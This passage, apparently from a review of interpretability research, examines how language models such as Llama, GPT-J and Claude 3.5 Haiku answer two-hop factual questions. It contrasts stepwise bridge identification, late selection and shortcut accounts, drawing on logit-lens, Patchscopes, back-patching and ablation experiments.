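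Some heads, called subject heads, draw at least ten times as much from the subject as from the relation. They raise the scores of words associated with the subject, whatever the relation is. For example, one raises the score of "basketball" even when the prompt is about Michael Jordan's country. Relation heads respond mainly to the relation, so for the same prompt they raise the scores of many countries without favoring the right one. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers at the final position raise the scores of many answers of the right type. Most of these components could not produce the correct answer alone, but the model gets it right because their contributions overlap on the correct word.

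Invented numbers can illustrate the arithmetic for the Dallas question. Suppose the word "capital" adds 3 to the scores of Austin, Sacramento and Paris, and Texas adds 3 to the scores of Austin and Houston.

| Candidate | From "capital" | From Texas | Total | Probability among the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 3 | 3 | 6 | 87% |
| Sacramento | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4% |
| Paris | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4% |
| Houston | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4% |

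Only Austin reaches 6. Scores are converted to probabilities exponentially, so a lead of 3 makes Austin about twenty times as likely as any other candidate (e^3 ≈ 20). If only "capital" contributed to the scores, Austin, Sacramento and Paris would tie at about 33 percent each. Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models tend to use this method because several shallow calculations are easier to learn than one long chain.

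Neither contribution has to be computed before the other, which is why the additive account appeals to supporters of late selection. But the prompt mentions only Dallas, so the contribution from Texas needs another source. If the model represents Texas and that representation raises the score for Austin, the model has already identified the bridge entity, and addition is only the final step. The Dallas graph in Claude 3.5 Haiku has this form. If Dallas raises the scores for Austin and Houston directly, because the three cities often appear together in text, the model doesn't need to represent Texas. Chughtai and colleagues studied only one-hop facts, on a small handwritten dataset, so their results don't settle which of these happens in a two-hop question.

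### A contest between two candidates

A model can also choose between candidates by lowering the score of one of them. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) traced how GPT-2 small and the larger Pythia-6.9B choose between a stored fact and a false statement in the prompt. Given "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the model can recall Apple or copy Google. GPT-2 small favoured the copied answer in 96 percent of 10,000 prompts.

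The researchers first used the logit lens to follow both names through the layers. In GPT-2's early layers, Apple was strongest at the word "iPhone", and Google was strongest where the prompt states it. Both then built up at the final position, and Google began to pull clearly ahead after the fifth layer. To find out which components were responsible, Ortu and colleagues computed a difference for each attention block and each MLP layer:

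Δ = score added to Google − score added to Apple

A positive Δ helps the copied word and a negative one helps the fact. The attention blocks had larger values than the MLP layers, and the first five layers contributed almost nothing. Two attention heads, in layers 10 and 11, supplied about 70 percent of the network's negative Δ.

These two heads attend mainly to the word "Google". They favor the answer "Apple" by lowering Google's score rather than by raising Apple's. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied each head's attention to that word by five, the share of factual answers rose from 4 to 50 percent. Similar changes to three heads in Pythia raised it from 30 to 50 percent.

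A re-examination the following year, *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025), suggests that these heads suppress copying in general, not only the copying of falsehoods, and so favour the fact only when the word to be copied is false. The researchers replaced the false statement in the prompt with a true one, that Apple developed the iPhone. Heads that suppress only falsehoods should have had no effect here, but strengthening these heads made the models less accurate. GPT-2 gave the right answer less than 90 percent of the time when the researchers multiplied the attention by five, and less than 70 percent when they multiplied it by ten. Pythia also fell below 70 percent at ten, mostly continuing with "the" or "also".

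When increasing the attention makes a model give the fact instead of the copied word, the fact doesn't always come from memory. In 62 percent of GPT-2's prompts, the subject's name contains the answer. With the attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the fact in 71 percent of these prompts but in only 23 percent of the others. It gave neither candidate in 45 percent of the others. A head's effect can also vary with the kind of answer. One head in Pythia promotes the copied word when the answer is a location and the fact when it is a language.

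Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced most of the original findings but found that GPT-2's top prediction was the fact in only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, even when the false statement was left out. They removed the unsuitable prompts and ended the rest with a question ("What company developed iPhone?") instead of the repeated sentence. With no change to its heads, GPT-2 then gave the fact about 50 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the original wording. In Llama 3.1 8B, adjusting the most influential heads raised the share of factual answers only from 15 to 22 percent. The larger model may spread the work over more heads, or the logit lens may have failed to find the important ones.

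These experiments still support the claim that models select between candidates in their later layers, largely through attention. They give little reason to think that the attention heads involved distinguish correct candidates from incorrect ones. They are also only indirect evidence about multi-hop questions, because one candidate comes from memory and the other from the text.

### Several bridge entities at once

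Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, looked for competing candidates that all come from memory. Their 6,547 two-hop prompts ask about the country where a celebrity was born, for example its calling code, so the bridge is always a country. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. In the middle layers, the logit lens gave several countries high scores at once. These scores then fell while the scores of possible answers rose.

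To test whether the whole set of countries mattered, and not just the leading one, the researchers fitted a linear equation for each type of question:

answer scores = Q × country scores

The country scores are 117 numbers read from a middle layer, and the answer scores come from the last layer. The matrix Q depends on the second relation but is the same for every celebrity. From about two-thirds of the way up the network, the equation explained more than half of the variation in answer scores on average. For instance, a model that scored France above Belgium in a middle layer would tend to score Paris above Brussels in the last layer. The country scores also predicted the final answer scores better than answer scores read from the same middle layers did.

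This pattern is hard to explain if the model commits to one country and discards the rest. Shalev and colleagues did not test causation, though, so the celebrity's name might activate France and Paris separately, without France leading to Paris. They found a similar pattern for invented celebrities, about whom the models could have no stored facts, which makes that explanation less likely. The countries come before the answers here, as they do on the identify-then-use view, but the model carries several bridge entities forward instead of one.

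### Answers that appear before the bridge

Liu and colleagues go further and argue that the bridge doesn't have to come first. Their recall-and-extract account extends the two stages of single-fact recall to longer chains. Recall builds up from layer to layer at a single position. It also builds up along the sentence, because each further word makes some answers more likely, whether or not the model has identified the entities in between. Liu and colleagues write the result as a sum over possible paths:

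P(answer | question) = Σ P(path | question) × P(answer | path, question)

One path goes through every bridge entity, and another goes straight to the answer. Suppose the stepwise path has a weight of 0.7 and gives the right answer with probability 0.8, while the direct path has a weight of 0.3 and gives it with probability 0.5. The overall probability of a right answer is then 0.71, with 0.56 coming from the stepwise path and 0.15 from the direct path.

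They tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a dataset of questions with up to four hops. A four-hop question has three bridges between its source and its answer. For the main analysis, they kept a question only if the model correctly answered it and each of its single-hop questions. This left 408 questions for GPT-J (233 with two hops, 133 with three and 42 with four) and 1,214 for Llama (609, 330 and 275). They applied Patchscopes at the last token of the source entity and the last token of the question, and recorded the earliest layer at which each entity appeared.

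At the source, the entity Patchscopes found most frequently was often the first bridge. At the end of the question, it found the answer most frequently and rarely found the source. A stepwise model should represent the first bridge at the source in an earlier layer than it represents the answer at the end of the question. Liu and colleagues call the reverse order layer-order inversion. The table gives the average earliest layers, first for all Patchscopes outputs and then for only the 10 percent most similar to each question, a filter meant to remove noise.

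| Model | Hops | First bridge, all outputs | Answer, all outputs | First bridge, filtered | Answer, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 4.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3 | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 |

On average, the answer appears in an earlier layer than the first bridge only for Llama on four-hop questions, by 1.4 layers without the filter and 0.8 with it. A second filter, which removes the least relevant outputs across the whole dataset, reduces the gap to 0.2. On three-hop questions, the answer also appears before the second bridge in both models, but not when the table's filter is applied. The averages are therefore weaker evidence than the name of the effect suggests.

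The counts for individual questions are stronger. Among the Llama questions where Patchscopes found both the first bridge and the answer, the answer came before the bridge in 37.2 percent of two-hop questions, 46.0 percent of three-hop questions and 69.8 percent of four-hop questions. Liu and colleagues' statement that two-hop questions show no inversion is true only of the averages. The percentages are based on 258, 185 and 116 questions respectively, roughly half of those that Llama answered correctly.

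### Could the early answers be an artefact?

The earliest layer is an unreliable measure because a single false match in a shallow layer can determine it. If Patchscopes had a 2 percent chance of producing the right name by luck at each layer, it would do so at least once in the first ten layers for about 18 percent of questions (1 − 0.98^10). Liu and colleagues acknowledge that shallow layers often yield common names, such as countries and cities, that may match by coincidence, which is why they introduced the filters. Such coincidences would favor the entity with the more common name, which in many questions may be the answer.

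Some of the unfiltered results look like noise. For GPT-J on two-hop questions, Patchscopes found the answer at the source position at layer 3.8 on average, the bridge at 4.4 and the source at 4.8. Taken literally, these averages would mean that the model represents the answer before the entity whose name it has just read. With the filter, all three averages are about 4.9.

Patchscopes can also add information that the copied vector did not hold, so a vector that contains only "Dallas" and "capital" might be enough to produce "Austin". *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found a related problem with methods that describe internal states in words. For some tasks, the descriptions added nothing to what the describing model could get from the original input. The problem affects both sides of the dispute, because *CaKE* (2025), which Liu and colleagues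 cite as evidence for stepwise processing, uses the same Patchscopes prompt as they do.

Even if the early answer is real, it could still be a shortcut. Liu and colleagues required the models to know every fact in the chain, but they did not remove questions that a model can answer from part of the wording, which shortcut-free test sets exclude. For example, a model may easily guess the answer to a question that ends by asking for a continent. Liu and colleagues would accept that the early answer could be a shortcut, because they treat a shortcut as a case where the direct path determines the answer. However, this means the early answer supports the shortcut view as well as it supports theirs.

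### What happens when the researchers add noise

To test whether these early states affect the answer, Liu and colleagues ran each question normally, then again with random noise added to the source entity's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. They then repeated the normal run, but replaced one state at a chosen layer and position with the same state from the noisy run, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They did this at the source token and the last five tokens of the question, replacing either the whole hidden state, the attention output, or the MLP output.

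In GPT-J, damaging shallow states at the last tokens lowered the probability more than damaging states at the source, and the effect grew with the number of hops. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an "intuition-like" signal, a rough early estimate that influences the final choice. In Llama, the shallow states at the last tokens mattered much less than those at the source. Damaging deep attention at the last token also had clear effects, which fits the claim that attention extracts the answer there.

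The two main pieces of evidence for the account therefore come from different models. In Llama, the answer appears before the first bridge on average, but the early states at the end of the question have little influence. Those states matter more in GPT-J, where the answer appears after the first bridge on average at every number of hops. The noise experiment also doesn't identify what the states contain. A shallow state at the last token could carry the answer, a bridge or just some information about the source, and damaging it would lower the probability in each case. Copying in the state from a question with a different answer, as in the Gemma-2-27B experiment, would be more informative.

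Liu and colleagues also reinterpret two earlier experiments that researchers had taken as support for stepwise processing. In the first, using attention knockout to cut the last token off from earlier ones in shallow layers makes the right answer less likely. On the identify-then-use view, this is because the knockout keeps information about the bridge from reaching the last token. Liu and colleagues suggest that it instead weakens the early recall of the answer at that token. In the second, back-patching, which copies a state from a later layer into an earlier one, improves performance on multi-hop questions. They suggest it does so by strengthening the same early recall.

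Both explanations are possible, but they were fitted to results that the stepwise view already explained. The recall-and-extract account also allows either the bridge or the answer to appear first. Liu and colleagues call the first case the most probable path and the second direct recall. The account therefore needs some other testable prediction, such as how much the answer should change when a researcher replaces a particular candidate.

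### How a defender of stepwise identification can reply

Defenders of the view that models recall entities in sequence can point to results from other methods. *ACE* (2025) examines individual neurons in Qwen3-8B and in GPT-J, one of the two models that Liu and colleagues used, and reports that neurons activate in sequence along the chain of facts. *MicroLens* (2026) tests the Dallas question in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model, using 25 US cities for which the model names the right capital. At the last token, the state became readable before the capital in 92 percent of cases, at median layers of 23 and 27 respectively, out of 34. When the researchers replaced Texas with California at the word "Dallas", the model answered Sacramento. When the model made errors, it tended to give the state instead of the capital, such as "Florida" for Tampa.

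*MicroLens* also shows how much the apparent timing depends on the decoding method. At the word "Dallas", one method could decode Texas from layer 7, but the logit lens could do so only from layer 22. A bridge that seems to arrive late, or even after the answer, may therefore have been present much earlier in a form that the method missed. However, these are two-hop questions about well-known places, for which the averages of Liu and colleagues also put the bridge first. These results don't explain the 70 percent of four-hop questions in which Llama's answer appeared before the first bridge.

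Supporters of late selection can also explain the swap. In the worked example, replacing Texas with California moves 3 points from Austin and Houston to Sacramento and, say, Los Angeles. Sacramento now reaches 6, because "capital" was already raising its score, and the model gives the same answer that a stepwise model would. A successful swap therefore shows that the bridge contributes to the answer, but not that the model selected one bridge before it began to raise the scores of capitals. A better test would change the strength of the bridge gradually. A proportional rise in the capital's score, with the contribution from "capital" unchanged, would favour addition. If the capital's score stayed low until the bridge was clearly stronger than its rivals, that would favour a model that identifies the entity first.

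## The view that a model often answers without identifying the entity

Unlike the two views described so far, the shortcut view holds that the bridge entity often plays no part in the answer. A model that has read about the Eiffel Tower and Paris together many thousands of times can complete "The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is" without representing France. Its answer would be identical to one reached in two steps. Supporters of this view therefore argue that a high score on two-hop questions is weak evidence that a model works out the bridge entity.

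### How a model can be right without the bridge

The simplest shortcut is a direct association between the source and the answer, like the link from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Such a link can give the right answer by accident. For example, the answer to "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" is the United States, because she was born in 1984 and Los Angeles hosted the Games that year. But Johansson is also American, and her name appears near "United States" in many texts unrelated to the Olympics, so a model could answer correctly without identifying the year.

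A model could also ignore Johansson and name a likely host. This guess would have a fair chance of being right, because the United States has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country. The same approach works for any question where a few answers are very common, such as one asking for an official language.

A model can sometimes infer the bridge entity from a name in the question. When a model is asked for the governor of the state where the University of Washington is, it can get the state from the name without knowing anything about the university. This shortcut replaces only the first hop, since the model still has to find the governor of Washington, and it fails for Miami University, which is in Ohio.

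*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, also describes shortcuts that exploit the structure of a question. In arithmetic, models often treat a problem as a bag of words and ignore the order of the operations. A model that did the same with relations would confuse the mother of the singer's father with the father of the singer's mother.

Researchers don't agree on how to recognise a shortcut. Liu and colleagues say a model takes one when it answers a multi-hop question correctly but fails one of the single-hop questions behind it. They suspect that weaker models do this more, and that all models do it more on harder questions. Their definition misses the Eiffel Tower case, because almost any model can say which country the tower is in and what the capital of France is, but it can still answer "Paris" without identifying France.

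### A test set without the shortcuts

In 2024, researchers built a test set called SOCRATES to rule out these shortcuts. They excluded questions whose source and answer might have appeared together in the models' training data. Most developers keep that data secret, so such a check has to use public text instead. The researchers also removed questions where a model could guess the answer from part of the wording or infer the bridge from the source's name. Their measure, latent composability, is the share of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly without writing any steps, counting only questions where it knows both facts.

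The best models reached about 80 percent when the bridge was a country, but only about 5 percent when it was a year, as in the Johansson question. The models could recall the separate facts in both cases, and they did far better when they wrote out a chain of thought, so the difficulty lay in combining the facts without writing out the steps. A plausible reason for the difference is that a country is among the first things a model recalls about a person or a place, while a birth year is one detail among many.

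The survey *Opening the Black Box* reports that removing direct shortcuts cuts performance by nearly a factor of three, and concludes that much of the apparent reasoning is illusory. It also reports that Patchscopes detects a representation of the bridge entity when a model reasons without a shortcut, but not on questions that invite one. The drop in performance is a reason for caution about older test sets, but a single overall factor is a misleading description of what models can do when the scores behind it range from 5 to 80 percent.

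Training models on invented facts is another way to exclude shortcuts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models trained this way fail to combine two invented facts but can combine an invented fact with a real one.

### Newer models

All the models in the SOCRATES results are now old, so the finding about years may no longer hold. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested later models on questions where the bridge is usually a number, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Greenblatt chose facts so loosely connected that a model is unlikely to have memorised a link between them, and made sure that always giving the most common answer would score below 5 percent.

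GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7 percent of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent. On three-hop questions, the figures were 3.9, 7 and 34 percent. For the two newer models, Greenblatt added a count from 1 to 300 after each question. The count contains no information about the problem, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute. Without it, Opus 4 scored 17 percent and Gemini 46 percent on two-hop questions.

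These figures are plain accuracies, which also fall when a model lacks one of the facts, so they are not directly comparable with the 5 percent for years. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's written reasoning, and instead counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that Gemini reasoned in text that the service did not return.

The most recent evidence is informal. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 newly written prompts with instructions to answer immediately. Four of the prompts have the same answer, the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor a certain airport is named after. These four differ only in how they describe the airport's city.

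| How the prompt describes the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

A model that guessed the element from the general form of the question should do about equally well on all four questions, since they have the same answer. But Astra's accuracy falls as the description gets longer, which suggests that it has to resolve each added part. The comparison is based on 20 to 50 samples per prompt, and Subramani accepts that Astra might skip a step on some questions.

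### Sorting correct answers into two kinds

SOCRATES removes shortcuts before the test. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, instead took two-hop questions that a model had already answered correctly and tried to find out which ones it had answered by a shortcut. For LLaMA-2-7B they started with 4,728 such questions and altered the wording in three ways:

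- They replaced words with synonyms. If the answer changed, they concluded that the model had memorised the exact wording (132 questions).
- They masked the source entity. If the model was still right, it must have relied on an association between the rest of the wording and the answer (728 questions).
- They masked the relations. If the model was still right, they counted this as a direct association between source and answer (1,018 questions).

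By this count, 1,878 of the correct answers, or 40 percent, were shortcuts. A reasoning set, built for comparison, contains questions that showed none of these signs and for which the model knew both single facts and named the expected bridge when it wrote out its steps. This set has only 328 questions, or 7 percent of the correct answers. Across eight models, including distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with up to 32 billion parameters, shortcuts made up 35 to 47 percent of the correct answers and the reasoning set made up 6 to 10 percent.

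About half of the correct answers went into neither set, so models may reason on more than 7 percent of the questions they get right. The third test also classifies answers as shortcuts too readily. With the first relation masked, the prompt becomes something like "The capital of the [MASK] of the Eiffel Tower is". A model can easily identify France from that prompt and then give its capital, which is proper two-step reasoning. The shortcut set included bridges of every type, from countries and people to years, so shortcuts were not confined to one kind of question.

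The researchers then compared what the model represents in the two sets. They applied the logit lens at the last token of the source's name, took the 1,000 highest-scoring tokens, and counted how many appear in Wikipedia passages about a given entity. They call this share the entity's attribute rate, AR, and combine two such rates in a ratio:

ARR = log(AR of the bridge / AR of the answer)

A positive value means the model's state at that position is more closely related to the bridge than to the answer. The ratios below use natural logarithms of the average rates.

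| Model and set | Bridge AR | Answer AR | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, reasoning | 58% | 38% | 0.42 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, shortcut | 5% | 35% | −1.95 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, reasoning | 61% | 40% | 0.42 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, shortcut | 8% | 38% | −1.56 |

The answer is about equally prominent in both sets, and nearly all the difference comes from the bridge. The sign of the ratio alone agreed with the researchers' labels on 86 to 92 percent of questions, depending on the model and the set. The difference is large for such a crude measure, though the bridge rate in the shortcut sets seems oddly low. The researchers illustrate a shortcut with the Eiffel Tower, whose top tokens include "Seine" and "Lyon", both associated as much with France as with Paris.

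A training experiment links the ratio to co-occurrence. Yang, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on text in which sources and answers appeared together more often. In the reasoning set, the bridge's rate fell from 58 to 27 percent, while the answer's rate barely changed. The ratio fell from 0.42 to −0.32, where a negative value indicates a shortcut. So a model that represents the bridge can largely stop doing so once it can associate the source directly with the answer.

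The ratio also correlated with whether false information changed the model's answer. The researchers took questions that LLaMA-2-7B had answered correctly and added a false statement about the first fact, for example that a man was born in Beijing. The ratio was negative for 77 percent of the questions where the model kept its correct answer, compared with 54 percent of those where its answer changed. This fits the shortcut view, because a false fact about the bridge can't change an answer that the model produces without using the bridge.

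The researchers tested whether the bridge matters to the answer by lowering the scores of tokens related to it at the source position and converting the altered scores back into a hidden state. The correct answer became less likely, more so in the 7B model than in the 13B. But they report this result only for the reasoning set. If the shortcut answers bypass the bridge, the same change should not affect them, and without that comparison the experiment can't show that the two sets work differently.

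### Correct answers about documents, with the bridge question wrong

A model can also appear to skip the bridge when it is given the facts. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, gave models a two-hop question and two documents. One question was what government position the woman who portrayed Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell* held. According to the first document, she was Shirley Temple, and according to the second, Temple was chief of protocol. They discarded every question that the models could answer from memory or from one document alone.

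They then asked each half as a separate question, first who played the part and then what position Temple held. The table shows how often Gemma-3-27B got the first question wrong and the second right, as a share of the two-hop questions it had answered correctly. In some tests, they translated one or both documents into another language.

| Language of the question | Both documents in the same language | At least one in another language |
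|---|---|---|
| English | 7% | 12% |
| French | 19% | 23% |
| Russian | 12% | 15% |
| Arabic | 10% | 25% |
| Chinese | 16% | 33% |

Failures on the second half alone were much rarer, at most 5 percent. Changing the language of the second document also lowered the score for overlap with the correct answer by 8.5 points, averaged over the models, compared with less than 1 point for the first document. On the face of it, there is often little need for the model to identify who played Corliss Archer in order to answer.

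Further tests by Meng and colleagues point the other way. They measured how much less likely the correct answer became when they removed parts of each document. The first document accounted for at least a third of the combined effect, and its share was usually larger when the model had failed the bridge question than when it had answered everything correctly. For the failed cases, they also inserted extra documents between the two. Documents on a similar topic to the first lowered the scores more than unrelated ones did, as expected if the model has to pick out the right bridge document from similar ones.

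So the model uses the passage that identifies Temple, although it can't always name her when asked. It may match her name across the two documents without forming an answer to "who played the part?" Some of the failures may also be due to wording. Gemma often gave two-hop answers in the wrong language when the question was in Chinese, Arabic or Russian and a document was not, and it may have done the same with the bridge's name. All of these cases would count as shortcuts under Liu and colleagues' definition, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

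### Memorised answers that still depend on the bridge

The shortcut view assumes that a model with a memorised answer doesn't need the bridge. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested this on small eight-layer transformers trained from scratch on facts about invented people. The training text contained facts, such as who mentors Adam and whom that mentor has a crush on, and two-hop questions with their answers. In 5 percent of the training questions, they replaced the correct answer with a random person. A model can produce these random answers only from memory, because no reasoning leads to them.

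The models learned to give these wrong answers almost perfectly and still answered new questions correctly. They learned the two-step method first. Early in training they gave the correct answer even to the corrupted questions, and they memorised the wrong one later. Even after that, a probe at layer 5 could recover the correct answer for more than 30 percent of the corrupted questions, compared with 5 percent by chance.

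The researchers then removed the bridge from the residual stream. They trained linear probes to identify it, deleted the directions the probes relied on, and repeated this until the probes' accuracy fell below 10 percent. As a control, they deleted a random direction. As expected, the models did much worse on new questions after the bridge was removed. They also became substantially less likely to give the memorised wrong answers, especially after removal at layer 2, but this drop was smaller than the one on new questions.

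Du and colleagues conclude that memory in these models builds on the two-step computation rather than bypassing it. The memorised answer seems to depend on several cues, including the names in the question and the bridge entity that the model works out from them. In their experiments, disabling attention heads that carry one of these cues again disrupted memorised answers less than reasoned ones, presumably because the other cues remained.

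This is a problem for a strict version of the shortcut view, but it may not apply to the Eiffel Tower example. In the invented world, each person is the source of 400 questions (20 first relations times 20 second relations), so the name alone can't identify the memorised answer, and the bridge is a useful extra cue. By contrast, "Eiffel Tower" and "capital" are enough to identify Paris. The order of learning may also matter. These models had a two-step method before they memorised anything, whereas a large model may well link the Eiffel Tower to Paris long before it can chain two facts. The removal could also have deleted some information about the source, because in this data the source and the first relation together determine the bridge.

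### What a test has to rule out

How well the shortcut view holds depends on the relation. In 2024, models rarely combined two facts without writing out the steps when the questions involved years, but this was not rare for countries. Newer models do it more often for numbers in general. The claim that a correct answer usually comes from a direct association is most plausible where the source and answer often appear together, as landmarks and capital cities do, or where a few answers cover most cases. The claim is hard to believe when the question identifies an element by an inventor's age at death. Results averaged over relations can support either side, depending on the mix of questions.

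A test can treat a correct answer as evidence that a model identified the bridge only after establishing that the model can recall both facts and that the source's name doesn't reveal the bridge. The source and the answer should rarely appear together in text, and guessing the most common answer should score poorly. The model should also fail when the question leaves out the source. A stricter test also requires it to fail when the question leaves out the first relation, but this will exclude some questions that the model answers by identifying the bridge. For questions about documents, the test should include a rival document that identifies someone else, so that the model can't succeed by finding the only name that fits.

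Even when a question passes all of these checks, a correct answer shows only that the model combined the facts somehow. A researcher has to intervene to show that the model used the bridge. The result for memorised answers in small models suggests that removing the bridge is not enough, since that can also damage a memorised answer. Replacing the bridge, as in the swap of Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku, is more informative, because a memorised answer would not change to match the new bridge.

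## Why a model that knows both facts still gives the wrong entity

A model can know who sang "Superstition" and who Stevie Wonder's mother is, and still fail when a question combines the two. In the study of bridge routing heads, Llama 3.1 70B failed this way on about 65 percent of the filtered English questions. The three views make different predictions about these failures. If the model identifies the bridge and then uses it, Wonder should be decodable, but in layers too high for the model to then retrieve his mother's name. If it selects late, the right name should be present but weaker than a wrong one. If it relies on shortcuts, it should fail where training never linked the song to the answer, whether or not it represents Wonder.

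### A second hop that starts too late

Biran and colleagues looked for signs that six LLaMA and Pythia models resolve the bridge entity late. For each model, they collected two-hop prompts that it answered correctly and 202 to 595 that it got wrong even though it could answer both single-hop questions. They had already removed prompts that the model could answer without the source entity or without the first relation.

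Patchscopes was applied at the last token of the source's name, where the description of the bridge is complete, and at the last token of the prompt, where the model answers. When the model was right, the bridge appeared at the source's name in 46 to 75 percent of cases, mostly in early layers, and the answer appeared at the end of the prompt in 71 to 86 percent, on average 4 to 9 layers later. When the model was wrong, the bridge still appeared in 41 to 78 percent of cases, so the first hop had apparently worked in many of the failures.

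The bridge tended to appear later in the failures, but the table shows that the difference is uneven. The last two columns give the share of failures that Biran and colleagues could repair with back-patching.

| Model | Bridge appears, correct cases (layer) | Bridge appears, failures (layer) | Repaired at source's name | Repaired at end of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
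| LLaMA 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

In two of the six models, the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the failures than in the correct cases, and in LLaMA 2 7B the delay was only 0.2 layers. LLaMA 3 8B fits the account best. In its failures, the first sign that important information was moving from the source's name to the end of the prompt came at layer 7.5 on average, more than four layers before the bridge could be decoded. Information also moved earlier in the failures of four other models, but the scoring may explain part of this pattern. One sign of movement was that blocking attention between the two positions affected the output. In correct cases, this counted only if the model lost the right answer, while in failures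 any change in the generated text counted, which is easier to trigger.

Back-patching tests the explanation more directly. If Wonder becomes readable at layer 20 but layer 12 holds his mother's name, the researcher saves the vector from layer 20 and reruns the prompt with that vector copied into the same position below layer 12. The pass then continues normally, so the model can use its lower layers again, this time with Wonder already identified. The researcher doesn't need to know who the bridge is, and adds no information from outside the prompt.

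Back-patching repaired between 32 and 66 percent of the failures, depending on the model and the position. But Biran and colleagues tried every pair of a higher and a lower layer, and counted a failure as repaired if any pair gave the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. If each had a 0.1 percent chance of giving the right answer by luck, and the attempts were independent, about 39 percent of failures would count as repaired (1 − 0.999^496). Neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so the attempts aren't independent and the true inflation is probably smaller. Still, the figures are an upper limit on what anyone could achieve by choosing a pair in advance, and Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions. The 100 percent they report for questions the model already answered correctly has the same weakness, since only one pair had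 to give the right answer.

In LLaMA 2 13B, successful patches at the source's name came mostly from low layers, where the model is still working out the bridge, so many of them may have helped the model finish the first hop rather than made up for the bridge being resolved too late. At the end of the prompt, successful patches typically moved a vector from the upper layers to much lower ones, as the account predicts.

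In 33 to 65 percent of the failures, Patchscopes detected the correct answer at the end of the prompt. The second hop seems to have produced the right answer in those cases, but the model gave a different one, which fits badly with lateness as the explanation.

### When the bridge beats the answer

In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) studied which entity the model gives instead of the correct one. They changed the word order of the usual prompt, from "The spouse of the mother of Mozart is" to "Mozart's mother's spouse is". This makes the task harder because the model now reads "Mozart" and "mother" before it reaches "spouse", whereas in the usual order it has read both relations by the time it reaches Mozart's name.

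To trace where the answer comes from, they developed a method called logit flow. It divides the output of each layer into the contributions of single neurons, in the attention heads as well as the MLP layers. The importance of a neuron is the amount by which it raises the log probability of the predicted word s:

importance = log p(s | h + v) − log p(s | h)

Here h is the vector entering the layer and v is the neuron's contribution. A neuron that raises the probability of "Maria" from 10 to 15 percent scores log 1.5, or about 0.41. Neurons in the early layers rarely affect the output directly, so Yu and colleagues scored them by how strongly they activate the 300 most important attention neurons in later layers. Adding up the scores by layer and position shows the layers and positions through which the model reaches the answer.

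For single facts such as "Mozart's mother is", the map for LLaMA-2-7B showed four stages:

- Entity subject enrichment: at "Mozart", MLP neurons add features associated with him.
- Entity attribute extraction: attention neurons at the same position draw out some of these features. They include both Maria, his mother, and Leopold, his father, because the model hasn't yet read the relation.
- Relation subject enrichment: at "mother" and at the final word, MLP neurons in higher layers process these features together with the relation.
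- Relation attribute extraction: attention and MLP neurons at those positions bring out "Maria".

The first two stages take place roughly in layers 7 to 20 and the last two in layers 20 to 31. A two-hop question needs all four stages twice, but few layers remain by the time the model has found Maria.

Yu and colleagues then took 568 two-hop questions in which the source, bridge and answer were all people, and compared the scores of three candidates. The correct answer scored highest in 52.3 percent of cases and the bridge in 42.4 percent. The person reached by applying the second relation directly to the source (Mozart's own spouse, Constanze) scored highest in only 5.3 percent. Because the test compared only these three names, it didn't measure how often the model would have given a fourth.

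In the questions where the model answered with the bridge, the position of the first relation had a stronger influence than in those it got right. Later words can't affect the model's state at an earlier word, so its state at "mother" is the same whether the sentence continues with "is" or with "'s spouse is". In the upper layers, that state already promotes "Maria" as the next word. The model needs the bridge from this state to find the spouse, but when the final position picks it up at about layer 28, it strongly raises the score of "Maria". It also activates whatever layers 28 to 31 store about Maria's spouse, which raises the score of "Leopold", but by less.

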